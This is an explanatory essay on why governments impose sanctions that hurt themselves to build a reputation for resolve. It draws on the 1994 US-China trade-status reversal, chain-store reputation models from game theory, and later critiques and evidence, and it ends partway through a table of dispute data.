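# Reputation as a reason to impose sanctions that hurt the sender

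## Why a government might impose sanctions that cost it dearly

Economic sanctions are restrictions that a government places on trade, finance or aid with another country to change or punish what that country's government does. They are usually import and export limits, asset freezes, investment restrictions or cuts in foreign aid. Researchers call the state or coalition that threatens or imposes a sanction the *sender*, and the state it is aimed at the *target*. The *sender cost* is the harm a sanction does to the sender: lost trade, higher prices at home, retaliation by the target, and lost trust among those who had counted on the trade staying open.

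Governments sometimes sanction an important trading partner for something it has already done, even though the sanction hurts their own economies and is unlikely to undo what the partner did. Judged on that case alone, the sanction is a loss. One explanation is that the sender accepts the loss to make its later threats believable to *onlookers*, third states that watch how the sender treats the target and may later face the same choice.

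The puzzle would also arise for an AI agreement, meaning an international agreement limiting how states and their companies develop or use advanced AI. A state that broke one might be a large economy whose trade the other members need, and the capability it had gained might be impossible to take back. The case for punishing it would then rest largely on deterring other states from doing the same.

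*Credibility* is how likely others think it is that the sender will carry out a particular threat. *Reputation for resolve* is what others believe, from a state's past conduct, about its willingness to bear costs to carry out its threats. Reputation is only one source of credibility, since a threat that would cost the sender nothing to carry out can be credible even from a government with no record. Kleinberg (2008), in *Reputations in Economic Coercion*, argues that a sender's record of following through matters because threats are easy to make and sanctions are expensive to impose, so a target needs some way to tell a bluff from a real intention. The sender has much to gain from a successful threat, because if the target gives in, nobody has to bear the cost of the sanction.

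### A threat the United States did not carry out

The United States faced this choice over China in 1994, and declined to pay.

China had held most-favoured-nation status in American trade since 1980, which gave it roughly the same low tariffs as most other trading partners. Because China did not have a market economy, a 1974 law, the Jackson-Vanik amendment, required the president to renew the status every year. The legal test for renewal concerned only freedom to emigrate. After the Chinese army crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in June 1989, members of Congress tried each year to end the status or attach human rights conditions to it. In 1992, both chambers passed two bills with conditions, and President George H. W. Bush vetoed them.

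Bill Clinton, who had attacked Bush's China policy in the 1992 election campaign, then set conditions himself. On 28 May 1993 he promised "a resolute insistence upon significant progress on human rights in China" (Clinton 1993, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). He extended China's trade status for twelve months and made the next renewal depend on that progress. His executive order set two firm requirements, on emigration and on exports made with prison labour. On everything else, including political prisoners and Tibet's religious and cultural heritage, the secretary of state would judge whether China had made "overall, significant progress".

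Carrying out the threat would have been expensive. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, collected estimates of the cost in *U.S. Government Policy Issues Affecting U.S. Business Activities in China* (1994), three weeks before the decision. The tariff on Chinese silk clothing would have risen from 6.9 to 65 per cent, and on audio tape players from 3.7 to 35 per cent. One consultancy put the cost to American consumers at $10 billion to $14 billion a year. (Supporters of unconditional renewal relied on that figure, so it may be high.) Exporters, who had sold China $7.5 billion of goods in 1992, also expected it to retaliate. China stood to lose too, since the United States bought 32 per cent of its exports. But a State Department official told GAO that none of China's other trading partners intended to follow the American lead.

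In *The President's News Conference* of 26 May 1994, Clinton (1994) accepted his secretary of state's finding that China had not made overall significant progress on human rights, but renewed its trade status. He also ended the link between trade status and human rights for later years. He kept the narrower sanctions that dated from Tiananmen and banned imports of Chinese guns and ammunition. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Reverses His Policy, Renews China Trade Status* (1994), these imports were worth about $100 million a year, out of roughly $31 billion in Chinese exports to the United States. The ban therefore affected about a third of one per cent of the trade that the original threat had covered.

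This is close to a textbook case of *backing down*, which means threatening a sanction, meeting defiance and not imposing it. The fit is imperfect because China had not defied the threat entirely. Clinton pointed to settled emigration cases, an understanding on prison labour and the release of some prominent dissidents. Opponents thought these steps were small. Representative Chris Smith of New Jersey cited the campaign group Human Rights Watch/Asia, which had counted 25 known releases of political or religious prisoners since the executive order and well over 100 new arrests.

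Clinton opened his remarks with the $8 billion of exports and the 150,000 jobs they supported, but he defended the decision on other grounds. He argued that trade and contact would do more for human rights than isolation would, and that no great nation likes to look as if it is reforming under foreign pressure. He added that no other country had joined the policy. If he was right, withdrawing the trade status would have been a mistake even as human rights policy, and the only remaining reason to do it would have been to keep his promise.

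### What critics said it would cost later

Many critics focused on that promise, though they had different audiences in mind. George Mitchell, the Senate majority leader and usually Clinton's ally, was thinking of China. He told reporters that each concession to Beijing had encouraged its intransigence. Lane Kirkland, president of the AFL-CIO trade union federation, thought the decision sent the whole world the message that profits matter more to America than people.

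Jim Bunning, a Republican from Kentucky, made the reputation argument most bluntly in August 1994, when the House of Representatives debated a bill to withdraw China's trade status only from goods made by its army and state enterprises. In the Congressional Record's *United States-China Act of 1994* (1994), he warned that American credibility "will be devastated" if Congress did nothing. He said it was easy to get tough with Cuba, Laos or Montenegro, because the United States loses little by standing on principle with small countries. The House instead acted to continue China's trade status.

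A government can gain a reputation for bearing the costs of sanctions only by imposing sanctions that are costly to it. If it imposes them only when they cost it almost nothing, observers learn very little about what it will do when the cost is high.

Two years after the reversal, Mike Jendrzejczyk, the Washington director of Human Rights Watch/Asia, told the Los Angeles Times (1996) that it had undercut American credibility on human rights worldwide. In the same article, John Shattuck, the assistant secretary of state for human rights, denied this, saying that the decision concerned one trade privilege and one country and that other governments should not take it as a message to them. Kleinberg quotes the economist Rudiger Dornbusch, also in 1996, on a worldwide assumption "that the U.S. is unwilling to back its interests".

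All this is weak evidence of lost reputation. The speakers were Americans arguing about American policy, most of them with a side to defend, and none of them pointed to a government that had changed its behaviour because of what happened to China's tariffs. China was also far from the only reason for doubt. One press comment collected in the Heritage Foundation's *Innocents Abroad*, a survey of foreign views of Clinton, described a general "habit of talking tough and then retreating", which the writer thought was doing damage in Haiti, among other places. Nobody can isolate the effect of a single retreat from a comment like that. GAO, which was not trying to win a vote, had written before the decision that it was unclear how renewal would affect the credibility of later foreign policy, and that still seems the fairest judgment.

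### The sanctions paradox

The political scientist Daniel Drezner uses the term "sanctions paradox" for the pattern that governments are most willing to sanction the targets least likely to concede. *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (Drezner 1998) explains this pattern by how often two governments expect to clash in future. A sender that expects frequent clashes will sanction readily, even at high cost, because it worries about its reputation and about which side gains more. But the target expects the same clashes and has the same worries, so it concedes less. *The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner 1999) argues that adversaries therefore sanction each other often but rarely win concessions, while allies, who worry less about their reputations with each other, are reluctant to sanction but can win a good deal when they do. If Drezner is right, we should expect to see expensive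 sanctions fail wherever reputation matters most to both sides, and such a failure need not mean that the sender miscalculated.

### The reputational motive as a sum

What would a government have to believe for such a sanction to be worth its price? Suppose the sanction will not move the target at all. Then punishing pays if

*c* < Σ (*d* × Δ*p* × *h*)

Here *c* is the total sender cost over the life of the sanction. The sum covers every later opportunity for a state to commit a similar violation. For each opportunity, Δ*p* is how much punishing this time lowers the probability of a violation, *h* is the harm the violation would do, as the sender values it, and *d* is the time discount, equal to 1 for an opportunity today and smaller for later ones.

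The political scientists Dean Lacy and Emerson Niou, who modelled sanctions as a game, argue that a sanction that fails to change its target's behaviour can still benefit the sender's reputation. An analyst who counts a sanction as a success only when the target gives way will therefore miss any deterrent effect on other states. But a government can also use this argument to excuse any failed sanction, and checking that excuse requires looking at what other states did afterwards.

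A rough calculation shows how demanding the inequality is. Assume that one year of sanctions costs $12 billion, the middle of the consumer-cost range for China, ignoring retaliation. Assume also, for illustration, that ten similar opportunities lie ahead and that punishing China would cut the probability of violation by two percentage points each time. The sanctions would then prevent 0.2 violations, so they break even only if an average violation does the United States $60 billion of harm. If the opportunities arrive once a year and the government discounts at 5 per cent, the figure rises to about $78 billion. If the sanctions last five years instead of one, it is $300 billion before discounting. If Δ*p* is ten points rather than two, the original $60 billion falls to $12 billion.

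So much depends on Δ*p*, which nobody had measured in 1994. Even *c* was in dispute. In the House debate, opponents of the narrower bill said it would interrupt as much as $17 billion of imports, while Smith put the trade affected at about $5 billion. Neither figure measures *c*, because a country that loses access to $5 billion worth of shoes and toys can buy most of them elsewhere at a higher price, and mainly loses the difference.

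Δ*p* compares a future in which the sender punishes with one in which it does not, and the second may be worse than the present. Clinton's order of May 1993 made renewing China's status in 1994 a retreat. Without the order, renewal would have been routine, and onlookers would have learned little from it. A public threat therefore raises the reputational stakes of the decision that follows, which is as good a reason to be careful about making threats as it is to carry them out.

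### When the right-hand side is large

The total reputational benefit of a sanction is large only if onlookers see the sanction, take it as a sign of resolve, will face the same choice themselves, and fear being sanctioned more than they value the violation.

The fight over China's trade status was public and recurred every year, so foreign governments could easily follow it, but it was harder for them to judge what it showed about American resolve. The coalition that wanted to use the annual renewal against Beijing included human rights activists, conservative anti-communists and, as Kleinberg notes, protectionists who had their own reasons to keep Chinese goods out. A foreign government that saw this coalition win might have concluded only that American manufacturers had lobbied effectively. Domestic politics can produce a costly sanction even when no one considers how other governments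 will see it, and a government that suspects this has no reason to change its estimate of the sender's resolve.

It is also unclear which governments were supposed to learn from Washington's treatment of China. Bunning counted nine countries without most-favoured-nation status, with a combined population of 145 million. Countries that small had no grounds to expect the same treatment as China, whatever Washington decided. The governments with most to learn were those of other large trading partners with poor human rights records, and there were few of them.

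The last condition is that the onlooker values the violation enough to have risked the old threat, but not enough to risk the stronger one. Let *v* be the value it places on the violation, *s* the loss it would suffer from the sanction, and *q* the credibility of the threat. In the simplest case it holds back when *q* × *s* is greater than *v*. Suppose that *s* is 100 and that punishing an earlier violator raises *q* from 0.2 to 0.4, which raises the expected loss from 20 to 40. An onlooker that values the violation at 30 now holds back. One that values it at 10 was holding back already, and one that values it at 120 will go ahead even if it is certain of punishment. Punishing the earlier violator therefore deters only those additional states that value the violation at between 20 and 40. A government that believes it would lose power by freeing its dissidents values the violation too highly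 to be deterred this way, and by Clinton's own account the Chinese leadership in 1994 was preoccupied with keeping order at a time of political tension.

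## The chain-store model of reputation for toughness

The inequality above assumes that punishing one state makes later violations less likely. Game theorists had trouble explaining why this should hold among governments that think ahead, and the explanation they found in 1982 works only under certain conditions.

Textbooks in industrial economics suggested that a firm selling in several markets might cut its prices ruinously in one of them to scare rivals away from the others. In 1978 the German economist Reinhard Selten modeled this reasoning as a game between a chain store and a series of would-be competitors, one in each of its markets. He found that the reasoning failed, a result economists call the chain-store paradox. If we treat the store as a sender and each competitor as a state that might break a rule, the paradox also applies to sanctions.

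### Why a weak sender never punishes

The possible violators move one at a time, and each can see everything that happened before. Each either complies or violates, and after a violation the sender either punishes or lets it pass. The payoffs below come from *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) and describe a *weak* sender, one that punishes only if doing so deters others.

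| What happens | The possible violator gets | The weak sender gets |
|---|---|---|
| It complies | 0 | *a* |
| It violates and the sender lets it pass | *b* | 0 |
| It violates and the sender punishes | *b* − 1 | −1 |

Each column has its own scale. The violator's loss from the sanction counts as 1 in its column, and the sender cost counts as 1 in the sender's. The number *b* is between 0 and 1, so the violator gains something from a violation, but less than it would lose from the sanction. It equals the earlier *v* divided by *s*, so a state that values the violation at 30 and would lose 100 from the sanction has a *b* of 0.3. The number *a* is greater than 1, so one violation harms the sender more than imposing one sanction does.

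Suppose first that there is only one possible violator. Once it has violated, punishing it would lower the sender's payoff by 1 and change nothing, so the sender does not punish. The violator expects this and violates. There is another pair of strategies that neither side would want to abandon alone: the sender threatens to punish, and the other state complies. The sender loses nothing by making the threat as long as the other state complies. But the sender would not want to carry out the threat after a violation, so the other state has no reason to believe it.

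Now suppose that there are twenty possible violators, one after another. Every one of them violates and the sender never punishes, even though nineteen others are watching how it treats the first. The argument works backward from the last state. When the twentieth state violates, the sender has no later state to deter, so it lets the violation pass, whatever it did before. The twentieth state knows this and violates. Punishing the nineteenth could benefit the sender only by changing what the twentieth does, and the twentieth will violate anyway. So the sender lets the nineteenth pass too, and the nineteenth, knowing this, violates. The same reasoning applies to each earlier state, back to the first, and it would hold for a thousand states as well as for twenty.

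Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, show how strange this is. Even if the sender has punished each of the first fifteen violators, the sixteenth still expects to get away with it, because its reasoning takes no account of past punishments. Selten himself found it more natural to expect a sender to punish early and relent only near the end, but he could not reconcile this with players who reason perfectly and know that everyone else does too.

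### What a small doubt changes

Kreps and Wilson changed Selten's game only by making onlookers uncertain about the sender's payoffs. Onlookers assign some probability *p* to the sender being *tough*, meaning that it prefers to punish even when it considers only the present case. (This *p* is a belief about the sender, whereas the Δ*p* in the earlier inequality was a change in the chance of a violation.) A tough sender might have little trade to lose, or might enjoy the fight. In the model it gets 0 from punishing a violation and −1 from letting it pass. The sender knows whether it is tough or weak.

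The solution is a sequential equilibrium. At every point in the game, each player does the best it can from there on, given its beliefs, and updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. Let *n* be the number of opportunities left, including the present one.

If a state complies, onlookers learn nothing about the sender and *p* doesn't change. A tough sender always punishes, so a sender that lets a violation pass must be weak. In that case *p* falls to 0 and stays there, and play continues as in Selten's game, with each remaining state violating and the sender doing nothing. If the sender punishes a violation while *p* is above 0, the new *p* is the larger of its old value and *b*ⁿ⁻¹.

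A potential violator complies if *p* is greater than *b*ⁿ and violates if *p* is smaller. If the two are equal, it complies with probability 1/*a*.

A weak sender lets a violation pass at the last opportunity. Before that, it punishes for certain if *p* is at least *b*ⁿ⁻¹. If *p* is lower, it punishes with probability

(1 − *b*ⁿ⁻¹) × *p* / ((1 − *p*) × *b*ⁿ⁻¹)

and otherwise lets the violation pass.

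The powers of *b* come from working backwards. At the last opportunity only a tough sender punishes, so the chance of punishment is *p*, and the state complies if *p* is greater than *b*. One step earlier, a weak sender would like to pass for a tough one. If *p* is above *b*, it can do this by punishing, which lowers its payoff by 1 but secures compliance worth *a* from the last state. If *p* is below *b*, punishing every time would not work. Onlookers would learn nothing from a punishment they expected from either kind of sender, and the last state would violate anyway.

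The weak sender therefore punishes only some of the time, at the rate that makes a punishment raise *p* to exactly *b*. At that level the last state is indifferent between complying and violating. It complies with probability 1/*a*, which is worth 1 to the sender on average. This exactly offsets the loss from punishing, so the weak sender is willing to leave the choice to chance. Counting tough and weak senders together, the chance of punishment at this earlier step is *p*/*b*. A state complies if that chance is greater than *b*, which means *p* must be greater than *b*². Each further opportunity multiplies the threshold by *b* again.

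### The model in numbers

Kreps and Wilson illustrate this with *p* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.5. Since 0.5⁴ (0.0625) is below 0.1 and 0.5³ (0.125) is above it, a state complies as long as at least four opportunities remain, and deterrence fails only for the last three.

If twenty states take turns, the first seventeen comply. Even a weak sender would certainly punish a violation while five or more turns remain. With four left, when the seventeenth state moves, a weak sender would punish with probability 7/9. Including the one-in-ten chance that the sender is tough, the overall chance of punishment is 80 per cent, and anything over 50 per cent is enough to deter the state. If it violated anyway and the sender punished it, onlookers would raise *p* from 0.1 to 0.125.

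A weak sender can expect 17*a* in total from these twenty opportunities, compared with nothing in Selten's version. If the first state violated by mistake, punishing it would reduce the sender's payoff by 1 but preserve sixteen later cases of compliance, all of which would be lost if the sender let the violation pass. Even a weak sender would therefore want to carry out the threat, unlike in Selten's version.

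The table gives the smallest number of remaining opportunities at which a state complies, for other values of *b* and *p*.

| Temptation to violate | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.01 | *p* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b* = 0.5 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| *b* = 0.7 | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| *b* = 0.9 | 22 | 44 | 66 |

In the top row, a sender with a reputation a hundred times worse needs only six more opportunities. Kreps and Wilson call it remarkable that a one-in-a-thousand chance that the sender is tough will suffice if enough states are still to come. A more tempting violation raises the number of opportunities needed much more, as each column shows. At *b* = 0.9, where the violation is worth nearly as much as the sanction would take away, even the sender with the best reputation in the table needs 22 opportunities. In the dispute over China's trade status, the temptation was strong, and comparable onlookers were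 so few that the sender had far fewer opportunities than that.

In the early rounds, the only reputational benefit of punishing a violator is that it keeps *p* from falling to zero. Punishing does not improve the sender's reputation, because onlookers expect even a weak sender to punish. So a sanction that hurt the sender was not necessarily wasted just because nobody thought better of the sender afterwards.

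The other feature is that while deterrence works, the sender rarely has to punish anyone. Milgrom and Roberts expect it to punish only states too determined for the threat to stop. If that is right, the sanctions that are imposed are a poor sample of what a reputation achieves, because they leave out the states that complied.

The sender also has to care enough about the future. Kreps and Wilson show that a weak sender lets the first violation pass if it values the next opportunity at less than 1/(*a* + 1) of the present one. Even an endless run of compliance would then benefit the sender less than one punishment would hurt it. With *a* = 2 the threshold is one third, which most governments would exceed if opportunities came up every year or two. A leader who expects to be out of office before the next one might not. However, *a* does not have to be above 1. Punishing can still be worthwhile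 if a violation harms the sender less than imposing a sanction does, provided enough opportunities remain.

### Where the doubt comes from

If *p* is exactly zero and everyone knows it, Selten's argument applies in full. Kreps and Wilson point out that the change is abrupt, since as the number of opportunities grows, a weak sender's average payoff per opportunity approaches *a* for any positive *p*, however small, but stays at 0 if *p* is zero.

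The threat can work even when neither possible violator doubts that the sender is weak, as Milgrom and Roberts show in a small example. Adapted to sanctions, the example has three equally likely situations. The sender punishes automatically in situation A and is weak in B and C. The state that moves first always knows which situation it is in. The state that moves last recognises C but cannot tell A from B. A weak sender cannot tell B from C, so it does not know whether the last state knows it is weak. The sender gains 1 from each state that complies and loses 0.2 each time it punishes. A state gets 0.8 from complying, 1 from violating unpunished and 0 from violating and being punished.

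Suppose C is the true situation. If the first state violated and the sender let it pass, the last state would violate as well and the sender would get nothing. If the sender punished, it would lose 0.2, but it cannot rule out B. In B, the last state would still see an even chance of facing an automatic punisher, which makes violating worth only 0.5 to it, so it would comply. The sender's expected payoff from punishing is 0.3, so it would punish. The first state anticipates this and complies, even though it knows that the sender is weak.

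A threat of sanctions might therefore survive for years even if every foreign ministry privately thinks it is a bluff, as long as the sender is not sure that they all think so. A public retreat ends this because every government sees it and knows that the others have seen it too.

The main model in the same article handles the doubt differently. Every sender that weighs its options is hurt by punishing, though some are hurt more than others. Onlookers allow a very small probability that the sender doesn't weigh its options and always punishes. Milgrom and Roberts suggest several reasons why a firm might look like this, and these apply fairly easily to governments. The sender might be playing a larger game that outsiders cannot see, or it might have committed itself in advance. It might also consist of many people whose separate decisions do not add up to one consistent aim, which fairly describes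 Congress and the president dealing with China in the early 1990s.

This model limits how many times other states will test a sender that always punishes. If *b* is at most 0.25 for every state, the limit is 4 violations when onlookers put the chance of an automatic punisher at about one in a thousand, 9 at one in a million and 14 at one in a billion. The limit is the same whether twenty states are waiting or two thousand. If onlookers also think the sender might be a type that never punishes, some state is likely to test it early. Milgrom and Roberts also find that a reputation is worth more, and justifies a greater sacrifice, the more often the sender can use it and the sooner the next occasion comes.

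Selten's argument works backward from a known last opportunity, which the chain store has but governments do not. Without one, a threat to punish every violation can be credible even if everyone is certain that the sender is weak. But almost any other outcome is possible too. Milgrom and Roberts show that an endless game also has an equilibrium in which every state violates and the sender never punishes, and others in which deterrence works only on an arbitrary selection of occasions. A sender in an endless game can therefore have a reputation for resolve, but we cannot predict from the model whether it will.

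Kreps and Wilson acknowledge two weaknesses in their model. One lapse destroys a reputation for good, and they "plead guilty" to the charge that this inflates the reputation's value. They also suspect that a theorist could get nearly any result by choosing the initial doubt cleverly, and on how to choose it they write that "nothing in the theory of games will help one to do this". The argument for a sanction that hurts the sender therefore depends on evidence about what foreign governments actually suspect about the sender. If real onlookers forgive an occasional lapse, as people usually do, a sender has less to lose from one retreat than the model implies.

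### Senders that can run out of resources

The chain store in the model can fight as many price wars as it likes, but real governments can fight only a limited number of challengers. The political scientist Daniel Treisman shows in *Rational Appeasement* (2004) that this limit can reverse the model's advice to fight challengers.

In Treisman's model, a sender faces two states in turn, and each can give it something of value or refuse. If a state refuses, a strong sender can take it by force, but fighting harms both sides. A weak sender that fights gets nothing. Treisman adds the assumption that after one fight, even a strong sender can take only part of what it could have taken before.

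Suppose that the prize is worth 3, each side loses 1 by fighting, onlookers think the sender is strong with probability 0.8, and one fight halves what the sender can take in the next. If the sender let the first refusal pass and kept its strength, the second state would expect to lose 0.8 × (3 + 1) = 3.2 by refusing and 3 by complying, so it would comply. If the sender fought the first state to deter the second, the second would expect to lose only 0.8 × (1.5 + 1) = 2 by refusing, so the fight would instead lead it to refuse.

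A strong sender also sees this and lets the first refusal pass. Onlookers therefore do not take restraint as a sign of weakness, and a weak sender can safely imitate it. The strategy works only if the sender's reputation is already good, with *p* above one half, so it does not help a government that most others think is bluffing. With the numbers above, it also stops working if the prize is worth more than 4.

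Treisman writes mainly about armies and empires, but a sanction can similarly drain the sender. A government that has stopped buying from one large supplier depends more on the others, so other states can see that cutting off another would hurt it more.

His historical cases are imperial Britain and Habsburg Spain. Britain gave way to the United States over the Venezuelan border in 1895–96, over a Central American canal a few years later and over the Alaskan border after 1902. But when French and British expeditions met at Fashoda in Sudan in 1898, the Royal Navy mobilised and France backed off. Spain under Philip IV fought nearly everyone to protect its *reputación*. After Spain intervened in the Mantuan succession in Italy, funding for its forces in the Netherlands fell from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in 1626–30. The Dutch stepped up their attacks, capturing the Spanish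 treasure fleet in 1628 and part of Brazil in 1630.

Treisman wisely offers these cases as illustrations rather than tests, since only one of the three British concessions, the Venezuelan one, clearly came before Fashoda. But the cases count against the simple version of the chain-store model, in which France should have been emboldened by Britain's concessions and the Dutch should have been discouraged by Spain's belligerence.

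If sanctions would hurt so much that even a tough sender would decline to impose them, onlookers learn nothing from its refusal about how it would act when sanctions hurt it less. Treisman also argues that a sender expecting very determined challengers later has more reason to save its strength now, which is the opposite of what most people would guess.

### Violators with reputations of their own

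In the games so far, only the sender has a reputation to protect. In Kreps and Wilson's second model, one sender and one possible violator meet repeatedly, and each is unsure whether the other is tough. A tough violator would go ahead even if punishment were certain. A weak violator wants to be taken for a tough one, because the sender would then stop punishing it.

The violator then keeps violating and the sender keeps punishing, at a loss to both, until one gives in and so reveals that it is weak. If the sender gives in, the violator violates freely from then on. If the violator gives in, it complies almost to the end. At each point, a weak player weighs the loss from one more round against a small chance that the other side is about to give in. The longer the other side holds out, the more likely it seems to be tough.

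The starting reputations determine which side has the advantage. Let *r* be the probability that the violator is tough. In the continuous-time version of the game, the sender has the advantage if *r* is less than *p* raised to the power *b*/((1 − *b*)*a*), and the violator has it if *r* is greater. If *a* = 2, *b* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.1, the power is one half and the dividing line is about 0.32. If *r* is also 0.1, the sender has the advantage, and there is a 68 per cent chance that the violator gives in at the outset. In the other 32 per cent of cases the fight begins, and a weak sender can then expect no net gain from it, because the losses from continuing offset whatever it might win. So a one-in-ten chance that the violator is tough reduces the value of the sender's reputation by about a third.

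This happens only if the violator also expects many more rounds. When each violator acts only once, it has little reason to pretend to be tough, and a weak one nearly always reveals itself by complying. The contest therefore describes a long relationship between two governments better than a sender facing a series of different states. It fits the yearly argument over China's trade status fairly well, since Beijing could expect the demands to return every summer. It also helps explain Drezner's observation that adversaries who expect to clash again sanction each other often and rarely win concessions.

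In *Goliath's Curse*, the political scientist Todd Sechser (2010) asks why states often fail to get their way with threats even though they usually threaten much weaker adversaries. He argues that a target that gives in damages its reputation, because it then looks like a state that yields to threats, and the same challenger or another may make further demands. A challenger that understood this damage could offset it by asking for less or offering something in return, but powerful challengers tend to underestimate it and so offer too little.

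In the chain-store game, this would make the other state's payoff from complying negative instead of 0. If that payoff were −0.2 on the violator's scale, a state with *b* = 0.5 would behave as if its *b* were 0.7. With *p* = 0.1, the sender would then need seven remaining opportunities to deter it instead of four.

Sechser writes about military threats that demand a change in what the target is doing, using the example of the Soviet Union's demands on Finland in 1939. His argument probably also applies to sanctions meant to reverse a violation. It applies less to onlookers, because a state that never breaks the rule has not visibly given in to anyone. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) makes a related argument that power makes a state's threats more believable but its promises not to punish a state that complies less believable. A target that expects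 punishment either way has little reason to comply.

### When letting a violation pass looks strong

Kreps and Wilson noticed that their game has another equilibrium, in which even a tough sender leaves a violation unpunished. If it punished, onlookers would take that as a sign of weakness, and the next state would commit a violation too. Kreps and Wilson thought those beliefs implausible and ruled them out by assuming that punishing never damages a reputation for toughness.

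*When to Appease and When to Punish* (Levine and Ohanian 2024), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, reaches a similar result in a more natural way. In its model, a single challenger can make a small attack and later a large one. The sender announces in advance how it will punish each attack, but can later privately abandon the plan at a cost to itself. Some challengers will make the small attack whatever the punishment, though afterwards they try to withdraw and many succeed. An ordinary challenger weighs the gains from attacking against the punishment.

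If abandoning the plan would hurt the sender enough, it can do best by announcing that it won't punish the small attack but will punish the large one severely enough to wipe out the gains from both. Ordinary challengers then do nothing. Only committed challengers make small attacks. No threat could have stopped them, and many are about to withdraw anyway, so punishing them at this stage would mostly waste money. In this equilibrium, deterrence works even though the sender lets small attacks pass.

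When the sender loses less from abandoning the plan, and punishing badly hurts a weak sender but not a strong one, a different equilibrium can be best. Ordinary challengers always make the small attack to find out whether the sender is weak or strong. A strong sender punishes it and the challengers try to withdraw, while a weak sender lets it pass and they go on to the large attack. Restraint then reveals weakness, as critics of appeasement claim.

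Levine and Ohanian sort real cases into these categories. Turkey met almost no response when it invaded Cyprus in 1974, and over the next 49 years it attacked neither the Greek part of the island nor Greece, so they class it as a challenger with limited aims. Russia took Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022, so they class Vladimir Putin as a challenger whom nobody could have deterred. But they infer each challenger's type from what it did next, so the cases cannot show that waiting was the right policy. They allow that Hamas may have misjudged Israel's likely response when it attacked in October 2023, but do not consider whether Putin misjudged the West in the same way. If he did, a stronger response in 2014 might have changed his mind.

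Their model includes only one challenger, which may come back, and no onlookers. A sender that wanted other states to read its restraint as patience would need them to know beforehand that it was saving its punishment for a worse offense. Clinton could not have claimed to be doing this in 1994, because he had publicly named the penalty a year earlier.

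## What observers infer from a costly sanction

In the chain-store game, onlookers are unsure only whether the sender is tough, and they know that its toughness will not change. A foreign ministry watching a real sanction has to work out why the sender imposed it, and most of the possible reasons may not apply to the next case.

Suppose a government stops buying from a large trading partner and accepts losing billions of dollars. It may be willing to bear such losses whenever a state breaks an important rule, as the model roughly assumes. Or it may have cared unusually about this violation, or had other suppliers that made the loss easier to bear than it looked. Its leader may have taken a personal interest and be about to leave office. An industry that competes with the banned imports may have lobbied for the ban. An observer that settles on one of these explanations still does not know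 whether the government would sanction it too.

How much a sanction changes an onlooker's view of the sender's resolve depends on how likely a less resolved sender would have been to impose it. Suppose an onlooker sees a 20 per cent chance that the sender is generally resolved, and thinks a resolved sender would impose this sanction nine times in ten. If less resolved senders would impose it only one time in ten, imposing it raises the 20 per cent to 69. If lobbying or a special interest in the case would lead them to impose it six times in ten, the figure rises only to 27. If the sender backs down in this second case, the figure falls to 6. So a sanction with several plausible motives may do little to build a reputation, even where failing to impose it would have badly damaged one.

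### The case against reputations for resolve

Several scholars doubt that onlookers reason from past conduct at all. *Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2015) summarises their arguments and sets out to answer them. Jonathan Mercer draws on psychology to argue that people tend to attribute behaviour they dislike to character and behaviour they welcome to circumstances. When an adversary stands firm, its opponent therefore attributes this to the adversary's character, but when the adversary backs down, the opponent concludes that it was in a difficult position and does not expect it to back down again.

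A state tempted to break a rule dislikes seeing a violator punished, so by this reasoning it should read the punishment as evidence of the sender's character and explain away a retreat. Punishing would then improve the sender's reputation, and backing down would not harm it. In the chain-store model, nearly the opposite is true, since punishing in the early rounds only preserves a reputation that one retreat would destroy. Mercer does not think a good reputation is guaranteed, though, because even victory in war may not impress people with strong motives to see a state as irresolute.

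Daryl Press's findings are more damaging to the reputational case for sanctions. He studied how leaders predicted their opponents' actions in European politics in the 1930s and in Soviet-American relations during the Cold War. Nazi leaders and American policymakers looked at an opponent's present power and its interests in the dispute, and Press found no evidence that they based their predictions on whether it had backed down before. An onlooker who reasoned this way about sanctions would ask whether the sender could afford to sanction it and how badly its own violation would hurt the sender. An earlier sanction against another state would matter only if it had left the sender poorer, and it would then make the sender's next threat *less* credible.

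Ted Hopf found something similar across regions. Soviet leaders did not draw conclusions about American behaviour in Europe or East Asia from what the United States did in places that mattered less to it. (John Orme disagrees, citing several cases in which Soviet leaders did take a weak American response as a sign of low resolve.)

Many leaders believe that reputation matters. In 1975, for instance, Gerald Ford's administration wanted to show resolve after the defeat in Vietnam, so it responded aggressively when Cambodia seized the American container ship *Mayaguez*. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo object that the sceptics cannot easily explain why so many leaders hold this belief. The objection is weak, because leaders can share a mistaken belief for a long time, especially one that helps them justify a firm policy to the public.

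Their other two objections are better. One is that past conduct and present interests are not rival explanations. Governments cannot directly observe how much another government cares about something, so they estimate it partly from what that government has done before. They may then say that it has strong interests without mentioning the incident that persuaded them, in which case a historian reading the records would find talk of interests but not of reputation.

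The other objection is that past conduct should have more influence before a crisis, when a government is deciding whether to start a dispute. In the middle of a crisis, leaders concentrate on new information, such as troop movements and what the other side is saying. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, pointed to Suez in 1956 and to Rhodesia as signs that Britain would make a deal rather than fight. A study covering only the weeks after the invasion would have missed this reasoning. Costa Méndez was wrong, since Britain sent a task force and retook the islands. The case shows that a reputation can form and influence a decision even when it is a poor guide to what a state will do.

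### Military challenges after a state backs down

To test the argument about timing, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used a standard record of 2,332 incidents between 1816 and 2001 in which one country threatened, displayed or used force against another. For each pair of countries in each year, they checked whether the first had started a dispute with the second, and whether the second had recently backed down, meaning that it had yielded in a dispute without using force. They gave each instance of backing down full weight in the following year, and it lost a tenth of that weight each year until it no longer counted after a decade. They controlled for power, distance, alliances, democracy and the number of disputes the second country had recently been in.

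| Recent conduct | Chance of a new challenge, compared with a country that had not done this in ten years |
|---|---|
| Backed down last year | More than twice as high |
| Backed down last year, counting only challenges by states it had not yielded to | About 60 per cent higher |
| Backed down over territory last year, counting only new challenges over territory | More than 15 times as high |
| Won a dispute by force last year | About a third lower |

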